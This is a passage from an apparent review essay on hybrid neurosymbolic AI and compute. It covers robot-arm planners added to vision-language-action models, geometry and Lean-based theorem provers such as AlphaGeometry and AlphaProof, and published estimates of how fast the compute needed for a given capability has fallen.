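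Most of the remaining failures came from perception. The model sometimes did not detect a small object, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop, and no planning rule can recover an object missing from the recorded facts.

### Adding planning to a large robot model

The other two studies kept the VLA and added a program to it. Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *SkipVLA*, noticed that a robot arm spends much of its time moving through empty space, which takes geometry but little understanding. In their system, a motion planner moves the gripper to a point above the target, and the VLA then grasps or places the object. The planner takes over again when the gripper opens or closes. A small added network chooses the target, using what the VLA has already extracted from the images.

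Two VLAs were tested on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each task. The table shows the average energy the robot's onboard computer used in successful attempts.

| Task | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with planner | Saving | MolmoAct2 alone | MolmoAct2 with planner | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one block in a box | 835 J | 578 J | 31% | 1,877 J | 712 J | 62% |
| Put two blocks in a box | 1,727 J | 1,051 J | 39% | 3,237 J | 1,562 J | 52% |
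| Stack three blocks | 1,976 J | 1,631 J | 17% | 3,830 J | 2,167 J | 43% |

The average saving was 29% for π0.5 and 52% for MolmoAct2, and success rates stayed the same or rose. On the tower, successes rose from 14 to 17 for π0.5 and from 9 to 11 for MolmoAct2. Agrawal and colleagues think the planner helps because it returns the arm to a familiar position before each grasp, so small errors are less likely to build up.

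The saving was smallest on the tower with both models, perhaps because more of the work was precise placement, which the VLA still had to do. A planner can also slow the system down. On three longer tasks in simulation, one of the two planners cut calls to π0.5 from about 32 to 24 but raised the average time from 15.7 to 17.8 seconds.

None of this reduces the compute needed to train the VLA, since Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 demonstrations per task before adding the planner. The design works only for picking up and placing objects, because it uses the gripper's opening and closing to decide when to switch.

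Their simulation results also suggest that a newer VLA might have done better in the Tufts test. On ten tasks that each involved moving one object, π0.5 succeeded 99% of the time without a planner. If it could move the Hanoi blocks as reliably, it would finish a seven-move game about 93% of the time, close to the hybrid's 95%. The tasks differ, so this is only a possibility. Even then, Duggan and colleagues expect a large gap in energy and training time to remain.

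Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, added rules for following instructions. If the instruction is to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer, a fixed grammar splits it into three steps: pick up the bowl, place it, and close the drawer. The VLA receives the current step along with the full instruction. The system moves to the next step when a small network's output indicates that the current one is complete and, for steps that involve grasping, the gripper's state is consistent with that.

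Zhu and colleagues trained on five demonstrations per task and tested on four groups of simulated tasks, with 200 attempts in each. The result was nearly null, with NS-VLA succeeding in 76.5% of attempts and VLA-Adapter, the network it builds on, in 71.2%.

Only one of the four groups used plans with several steps. In the other three, NS-VLA worked exactly like VLA-Adapter but had received extra practice in the simulator, so its gains of up to 6 percentage points came from that practice or from chance. In the multi-step group, NS-VLA scored 42.0% and VLA-Adapter 29.3%. But VLA-Adapter's score is the average of three training runs, which scored 0.0%, 42.5% and 45.5%. Without the failed run, its average is 44.0%, slightly higher than NS-VLA's score.

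The failed VLA-Adapter run also affected a larger test, in which Zhu and colleagues changed the lighting, camera angle, wording and other conditions. NS-VLA solved 77 more of the 1,200 cases than VLA-Adapter, which they report as a significant difference. But for the 300 multi-step cases they used the failed run, which solved none. On the other 900, VLA-Adapter solved 545 and NS-VLA 542.

Some evidence still favors NS-VLA. When Zhu and colleagues compared it with a successful VLA-Adapter run, it solved 47.1% of 2,519 altered multi-step cases, against 31.2%. On a real arm, it succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, against 40. Splitting up instructions may make a robot more reliable under unfamiliar conditions, although the extra practice could also explain part of the difference. That practice took 640 simulated attempts per group of tasks and added to the training compute.

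### How savings change with the task

| Study and task | What both systems shared | Effect on energy or compute | Who supplied the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duggan and colleagues: Towers of Hanoi | Simulator, camera views and computer | 81 times less training energy, about 10 times less per three-block attempt | People labeled transitions and a solver inferred the rules |
| Sadhu and colleagues: mixed questions | Language model and computer | 2.8 times less energy at 78% accuracy, 1.5 times more at 98% | Researchers chose the subjects and built the solvers |
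| Albinhassan and colleagues: household tasks | Model family, type of image and feedback | Up to 4 times fewer tokens and 5.6 times fewer images | Researchers supplied the action rules, and the tests supplied formal goals |
| Agrawal and colleagues: moving and stacking blocks | VLA and robot arm | 29% to 52% less energy to run | The motion planner used general geometry, and researchers wrote the switching rule |
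| Zhu and colleagues: simulated tabletop tasks | VLA and demonstrations, but not practice | Extra practice added training compute | Researchers wrote the grammar |

The savings tend to shrink as the large network handles more of the task. The studies use such different measures and baselines that comparing them provides only weak evidence for this, but comparisons within studies show the same pattern. In the Raspberry Pi study, a symbolic program cut the time for an arithmetic question from 6.3 seconds to a thousandth of a second, but it could not help with a word problem. In SkipVLA, precise stacking gave the smallest saving.

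There is a simple limit on what a hybrid can save if it keeps the large network. Suppose a symbolic program takes over a share s of the network's work at almost no cost. The system then uses 1 − s as much energy as before:

- Taking over half the work halves the energy.
- Taking over 90% reduces it tenfold.
- An 80-fold saving would require taking over almost 99%.

SkipVLA is subject to this limit because the VLA still does all the grasping and placing. The Tufts hybrid avoided it by replacing the VLA altogether with a planner, a detector and a few small networks. This was possible because the puzzle has few rules and requires few kinds of movement.

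Unlike a lack of structure, greater task length can increase a hybrid system's advantage. In the household study, the hybrid with a 4-billion-parameter model led the 27-billion-parameter model alone by 32 percentage points in VirtualHome and by 63 in ALFWorld, where plans can be much longer. The same complete set of action rules applies at every step, so the rules are more useful in longer plans, provided the model has identified the objects correctly.

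A task with unfamiliar instructions or actions is harder for a hybrid. If NS-VLA's grammar cannot split an instruction, the system passes it to the plain VLA, and the rules no longer help. To add a new kind of action, someone has to write another rule, specify how the gripper should behave, and train the network further on demonstrations of that action.

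## Leading systems that already use symbolic tools

The robot studies tested hybrids on small tasks, but some of the most capable systems in mathematics and programming are also hybrids, and developers have published compute figures for several of them. In geometry, better symbolic programs have made the neural network almost unnecessary, which is the strongest evidence so far that symbolic methods can replace compute. In the rest of mathematics, developers have mostly used symbolic proof checkers to put more compute to productive use.

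### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, proves theorems in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students.

Many geometry proofs need a point that the problem does not mention. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding the midpoint D of BC splits the figure into two triangles with the same three side lengths, and the equal angles follow. There is no limit to the points one could add, so the hard part is choosing a useful one. AlphaGeometry leaves this choice to a language model and the rest of the proof to a symbolic deduction engine:

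1. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and solves linear equations for angles, lengths and ratios, until it reaches the goal or runs out of new facts.
2. If it has not reached the goal, the language model proposes a new point.
3. The engine starts again with the enlarged figure.

The system repeats this up to 16 times, keeping the 512 most promising sets of added points at each stage.

The engine also produced the training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random figures, had the engine deduce all it could about each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, that point became an example of a useful addition. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million involved added points. The method needs no human proofs, but it used 100,000 processor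 workers for 72 hours, or 7.2 million worker-hours. The language model has 151 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems, while the engine alone solved 14. The engine solved 18 when hand-written heuristics chose the extra points, with a search budget meant to match AlphaGeometry's, and 15 when GPT-4 chose them. The trained network therefore helped, but more training data and search brought sharply diminishing returns. The system still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, and also 21 when it kept only 8 sets of points at each stage instead of 512.

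### Matching it without a network

Within three months, symbolic methods running on a laptop had come close to AlphaGeometry's score. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) revisits a 1970s technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and eliminates the variables. Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the problems. With a different setup, it solved 15, including two that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, and all but one of the 15 took less than five seconds. Combined with AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, it solved 21 without a neural network, with a limit of five minutes per problem.

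More surprisingly, adding points at random solved 25 of the 30 problems. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the deduction engine to run over 20 times faster, then let it try thousands of random additions on a machine with 64 processor cores. AlphaGeometry had used four graphics chips per problem and a shared pool of 10,000 processor workers. Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which lowers its score to 24.

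The full system, HAGeo, replaces most of the random choices with simple heuristics. It measures a drawn figure and favors points with an unexpected property, such as a midpoint that lies on a circle or a point where three lines meet. HAGeo solved 28 problems.

Duan and colleagues then collected 409 harder problems. With 2,048 attempts per problem, choosing points at random solved 204 and choosing them with the heuristics solved 263. With 8,192 attempts, the totals rose to 218 and 287. The heuristics helped more than quadrupling the number of attempts did, and their lead grew with more compute, contrary to what one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson. AlphaGeometry solved 177, though with a much smaller search than in its original test.

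HAGeo and AlphaGeometry use different engines, so HAGeo's lead does not show how much a network could add. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by testing the same engine with heuristics and with a network. With heuristics like HAGeo's, the engine solved 26 of the 30 problems and 270 of the larger set. With a 2-billion-parameter network choosing the points, it solved 28 and 270. When the network also received the diagram as input, it solved 29 and 278. The search budgets are not directly comparable, because one is measured in engine runs and the other in branches of a tree. Still, the network evidently added little to a good engine, even though it was over ten times the size of AlphaGeometry's.

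| System | What chooses the added points | Solved of 30 | Solved of 409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | nothing | 14 | not tested |
| The same engine with Wu's method | nothing | 21 | not tested |
| AlphaGeometry | network with 151 million parameters | 25 (24 after correction) | 177 or 112 |
| HAGeo's engine | chance | 25 | 218 |
| GenesisGeo's engine | heuristics | 26 | 270 |
| HAGeo | heuristics | 28 | 287 |
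| GenesisGeo | network with 2 billion parameters | 29 | 278 |

AlphaGeometry has two scores on the larger set because the HAGeo and GenesisGeo teams tested it with different search settings. The GenesisGeo team also left out five problems that AlphaGeometry's language cannot express. Differences of a few problems between rows therefore mean little.

Better engines have also reduced the compute needed to generate training data. The GenesisGeo team used 50 processor threads for 28 hours to produce a million problems that need added points. That is about 0.0014 thread-hours per problem, while AlphaGeometry's 9 million took about 0.8 worker-hours each, though the processors may differ. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports that a hybrid trained on 100,000 examples solved 22 of the 30 problems, one more than AlphaGeometry did when trained on 20 million.

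In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, DeepMind's Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) cut the symbolic engine's average running time on a set of hard problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. They also trained several Gemini-based models on about 300 million theorems, drawn from figures up to twice as large as before, and ran several kinds of search in parallel. AlphaGeometry2 solved all of the original 30 problems and 42 of a fuller set of 50, on which the first version had solved 27. One of the new models, with the new engine, reached 27 after training on just 200 million tokens. The better engine probably greatly reduced the compute needed to match the first version, but DeepMind used the saving to solve more problems.

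The symbolic solvers also depend on a lot of human work. People wrote their rules and heuristics, and each problem has to be translated into a formal language. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate the problems they collected, but fewer than 20% were translated automatically and passed a numerical check, so they corrected many others by hand. AlphaGeometry2's language still cannot express 12% of IMO geometry problems, including those about inequalities or solid figures. None of these solvers can do number theory, so they reduce compute only for problems in their narrow field.

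### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small trusted program can check step by step. It can be used in most of mathematics, where no engine can deduce everything of interest from a few dozen rules. At each point in a proof, Lean lists the known facts and the remaining goals. The user changes this list with commands called tactics, which can, for instance, split a goal in two. Lean rejects any invalid tactic.

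*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in Lean by trial and error. A network with 3 billion parameters takes the list of goals still to be proved, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search then tries out the suggestions. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof of five consecutive steps scores −5 and shorter proofs score better. The network learns only from proofs that Lean has accepted, so no person has to grade the attempts and persuasive but wrong arguments earn no reward.

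A reward this reliable is most useful when there are many problems to practice on, and people had written few in Lean. A translator based on Gemini turned about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. It translated only 60% of a sample of IMO problems correctly on the first try, but AlphaProof could still practice on mistranslated statements by trying to prove or disprove them.

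This practice with a symbolic tool probably took more compute than the network's pretraining, whereas pretraining accounted for nearly all the compute in the adapted language models described earlier. Translation used about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's own AI chip), and the main training by trial and error used another 80,000. Learning from human-written Lean proofs had taken only about 10. Hubert and colleagues measured training in days on newer TPUs, which can do at most about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the main training took no more than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the chips ran at a tenth of that speed, it used more than twice as much compute as pretraining, which took at most 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

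AlphaProof can also use vastly different amounts of compute on each new problem. The table shows its results on past non-geometry IMO problems and on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Average compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

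At 50 TPU-days and above, the system generates hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem and trains a specialized copy of the network on them. Going from 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days multiplies the compute by 360,000 and raises the share of IMO problems solved by 25 percentage points. Training made the search more efficient, though. The final network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with 300 search steps. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more steps.

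At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, after two to three days of specialized training for each. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most university groups.

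### Olympiad gold in ordinary prose

A year later, language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose beat this score. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, with full marks on five of the six problems. Mathematics at this level therefore does not require proof checkers.

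The prose method also uses a lot of compute. Moshkov and colleagues entered the 2026 IMO with versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an Nvidia model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. The system had no proof checker, other tools or internet access. For each problem, it wrote 384 proofs in the first round, and two of the models each judged every proof eight times, for a total of 6,144 judgments before any revision. The system accepted a proof only if it got full marks in all 16 judgments, and otherwise revised the best ones and tried again.

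It scored 30 points, one above the threshold for gold. The run took about 4,800 GPU-hours in total, or 33 GPU-days per problem. This is fewer than the 50 TPU-days at which AlphaProof begins its specialized training, but Nvidia's chips are faster, so the two amounts of compute are in the same broad range. Neither figure includes training.

The judges gave substantial credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each only one point. A separate panel of models that graded the proofs after the contest made the same mistake as the judges. A proof checker such as Lean would have caught any invalid step and could have replaced the thousands of judgments with a mechanical check. Whether that would reduce compute overall depends on how much extra work it takes to write the proofs in Lean.

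We cannot tell from finished systems like these how much the symbolic part contributes. AlphaProof and the prose systems differ in network size, training data and search as well as in their use of Lean, and the problems were different each year. To isolate Lean's contribution, someone would have to train two copies of one network on the same problems with the same total compute, using Lean to reward one copy and model judges to reward the other. The GenesisGeo comparison is the closest to such a test in geometry, and it found the network nearly dispensable.

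### What Lean added to a 2026 proof

Large models and proof checkers now also work together on research problems. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic announced a refutation by its own AI the same day. ETH concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes/no values can satisfy a list of conditions, where each condition involves at most three of the values. According to ETH, any method must in the worst case take time that grows exponentially with the number of values. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, and the company published a proof in Lean, a proof checker.

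Lean established that every step of the formal proof follows from the last, but people still have to check that the formal theorem is the one in the paper, as Popular AI pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). Stefan Szeider checked this for OpenAI's proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he writes that the Lean theorem correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

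Checking a finished proof does not show how much compute the model used to find it. A checker may even lead developers to use more compute, because they can generate many attempts and automatically discard the invalid ones.

The new algorithm makes no practical difference to hybrids, even though it counts the solutions to a logical formula, the step that takes the most computation in systems such as DeepProbLog. Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, far more than any computer could store. Marra and colleagues note that existing solvers can handle some problems with millions of variables, though they aren't guaranteed to do so in the worst case.

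### Coding agents and the meaning of "neurosymbolic"

The most widely used systems that might count as hybrid are coding agents, which are language models that write a program, run it, read the result and revise. Whether they count depends on the definition. Marcus wants neural networks to recognize patterns and classical techniques to help with planning and reasoning. He argues that a language model is no substitute for a well-specified conventional algorithm where one exists. Coding agents fit this description well, since the network selects what to compute and an ordinary program computes it exactly. Marcus finds Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, "genuinely impressive", though he adds that it makes plenty of mistakes.

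Marra and colleagues make the broader claim that symbolic methods are already central to the leading models. Their claim covers both the solvers and proof checkers that models call when they run and those that provide feedback during training.

The objection is that such a loose definition covers nearly everything, even a chatbot that calls a calculator. Hybrids would then succeed by definition, and their success would give developers no guidance on what to build. The definition would also weaken Marcus's case for funding hybrids instead of language models, because language model companies would already be building hybrids.

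Mättas, Järv and Tammet use a stricter definition, in which symbols must take a direct part in learning or inference. It would exclude the Nemotron system, but probably not a coding agent, whose programs run while it works on the answer. For compute, who supplies the symbolic part matters more than whether a system meets this definition. People wrote HAGeo's rules, and the system needs no neural network, while a coding agent still depends on a large pretrained model to write its programs.

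Running code can save an agent steps while it works, and may let a smaller model do exact calculations as well as a larger model without the tool. But agents also use compute to write code, read error messages and try again, sometimes for hours. In training, automatic tests can check programs as Lean checks proofs, so a model can practice on huge numbers of tasks without a human grader. The tests need little compute, but the model also uses compute to generate every attempt.

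## How much compute a given capability has needed over time

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen quickly, probably by a factor of several each year. Better network designs, better training data and distillation seem to explain most of the fall. Even so, leading developers use more compute every year to build more capable models.

### Estimates of the fall

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If developers needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given score last year and need 2.5 × 10²³ this year, the gain is 4. A developer who still uses 10²⁴ FLOP can build a better model, which would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with last year's methods. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute.

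The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's performance to its size, its training data and its date. They estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient over that period, improving by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The compute used for training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so larger training runs contributed more to performance than better methods did.

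Anson Ho, the lead author, now thinks progress is faster. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, counting the training that follows pretraining, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho also concedes that the 2024 formula has a weakness, because it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If developers with more compute also have better methods, the formula cannot separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. As a rough check, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b can be compared with GPT-3. It took about as much compute to train but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

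Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the minimum fell. The estimated annual falls range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a weighted average of about 60-fold and a median of 16-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

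In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of using a model to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold.

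In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to build a price index like the ones statistical agencies use. The price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Uncertainty or spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
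| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Least training compute for a given score, 2023–2025 | 16- or 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 between scores |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price of a given score | 13-fold | 7 to 19 between types of task |
| Zhu | Price at constant quality, 2025–2026 | 2-fold | depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks |

### Why the estimates differ

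Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. This is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is possible, may know how the leader did it, and can train on text the leading model generated.

Distillation also makes the follower's compute look smaller than it was, because estimates of training compute usually count the student's training run and leave out the teacher's. But distillation cannot explain all of the progress, because some of the studies Ho reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

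Annual rates calculated from a few months of releases can be absurdly high. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. Scher's 30,000-fold line also covers less than seven months. One critic objected that Scher's averages depended on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1, whose developers used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. When Scher removed both models, the average fell from 60-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection and forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold over the next year. The median therefore seems a better guide than the number in Scher's title.

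Newer models may also score higher on benchmarks without being more capable, because developers can tune models to well-known tests and test questions can leak into the training data. This can make the measured rate of progress badly wrong even if the benchmark ranks models correctly. When Zhu left out the benchmarks with signs of leaked questions, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly fall in price changed by a factor of about 1.6.

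Prices also depend on more than the compute a model needs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Dividing Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall by 1.49 leaves an almost 9-fold fall to be explained by better models, better software for running them, and changes in profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score at first falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. A reader replied that AI companies also sell at a loss, so investor subsidies may account for some of the fall.

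Users may not spend less even when the price of reaching a fixed score falls. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. Roodman and Bye probably got a different result because they always take the cheapest model that reaches an old score, while many buyers move on to models that reason for longer. The rate of decline also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research which found that the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME.

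### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates describe progress as a steady rate per year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this progress to particular inventions. They concluded that most of the gain came from two changes and appears only in large training runs.

They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to see how much it contributes. On a small transformer, they tested the main improvements to its components, such as how it represents word order and updates its parameters. Most changes saved less than a factor of two in compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for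 better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token bring the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with compute. The older design was the LSTM, the leading kind of language network before transformers appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The researchers trained both kinds at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted these formulas to the best results:

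LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM trained with C uses about C^0.28/4,200 times as much compute as a transformer that matches it. This ratio nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, from about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 340 at 10²².

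By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the gain was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, close to the 60-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed to the same change. A transformer without the later improvements had almost the same exponent as a modern one, 0.089. Those improvements therefore gave a similar, modest gain at every scale tested.

The other change that mattered more at large scale was in how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following their formula would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, both should grow by similar factors. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that, if the Chinchilla law is correct, switching to it reduces the compute needed by a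 factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023. Their formula gives a factor of about 7 at 10²³ FLOP. They used the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, and it is unclear how many developers had followed the older advice.

The total gain by 2023 is the product of three parts:

- Switching from LSTMs to transformers saved a factor of 352.
- Dividing compute according to the Chinchilla law saved a factor of 3.7.
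- Everything else saved a factor of 2.6.

Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues compared their shares on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes, which multiply to about 1,300, account for 88% of the total. The 22,000 figure from 2024 is about 6.5 times their total. Better data, or many small improvements that they did not test, might explain the difference.

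A developer with little compute would have gained far less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress from 2012 to 2023 might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20. By comparison, chips that doubled in performance every two years would improve 32-fold in ten.

Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same transformer design with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of a simpler transformer. An old invention can therefore look like continuing progress because developers keep using it in larger training runs.

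### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so an estimate for 2023 extends the curves over about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents become large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of their paper extended the curves to around 10²³ FLOP and estimated a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

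The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years working out how to train large transformers but have published little on large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments don't cover post-training, which has produced much recent progress.

Scale may matter more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They assign a constant twofold gain to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that each find this gain grows with compute, though they disagree widely about its size. One puts it at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP.

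The broad conclusion seems more reliable than the exact numbers, because in Gundlach and colleagues' tests the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the measured gain under every assumption they tried. But nobody has run the same comparison near the scale of a leading model.

### What drove the gains

Ho doubts that better network designs can account for recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks better data explains much of the progress. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* makes what Ho considers the strongest case for this. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the skills developers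 want. They also pay people to produce data, and the supplier Surge AI had reached more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Some of the saving in compute has therefore come from spending more on human work.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much compute newer text and newer training recipes save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they collected one public recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one.

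These two factors multiply to 44, but the measured gain from changing both was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablations, the improvements together saved less compute than the product of their separate savings. Patel and Han's yearly rate is also about half the 3-fold rate in the 2024 study. They give several possible reasons, including the small scale of their runs and the choice of benchmarks.

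Better data may help larger models less. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits from careful selection, while a large one can learn from more varied text, even if much of it is poor. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to train on the same text more times. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han add that many model improvements also made very large training runs possible by keeping training stable, a benefit their measure doesn't capture.

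Better data lets a model reach a given score with fewer tokens, but only because somebody collected and sorted many more. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens, and the 2025 collection is far larger. The makers of the 2025 collection started with an enormous amount of web text and trained a classifier to pick out the parts that improve a model most. This reliance on better data fits Patel's view, described earlier, that models have become little better at learning from each example.

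One piece of evidence on the other side is that when Ho and co-authors tried to separate the sources of past gains, most of the improvement came from needing less data rather than fewer parameters. Ho considers this evidence weak because the uncertainty was very wide and small changes to the fitting sometimes reversed the result. Cleaner data would also produce this pattern without any change in how networks learn.

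None of these studies identifies planners, logic solvers or built-in rules as a main source of the gains. But their methods would mostly miss such a contribution, because they focus on pretraining and symbolic tools usually help later. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after pretraining, including giving a model tools. Individual techniques usually improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would have. Tools such as calculators and code interpreters are symbolic, so symbolic methods do contribute, but each of these techniques starts from a pretrained model.

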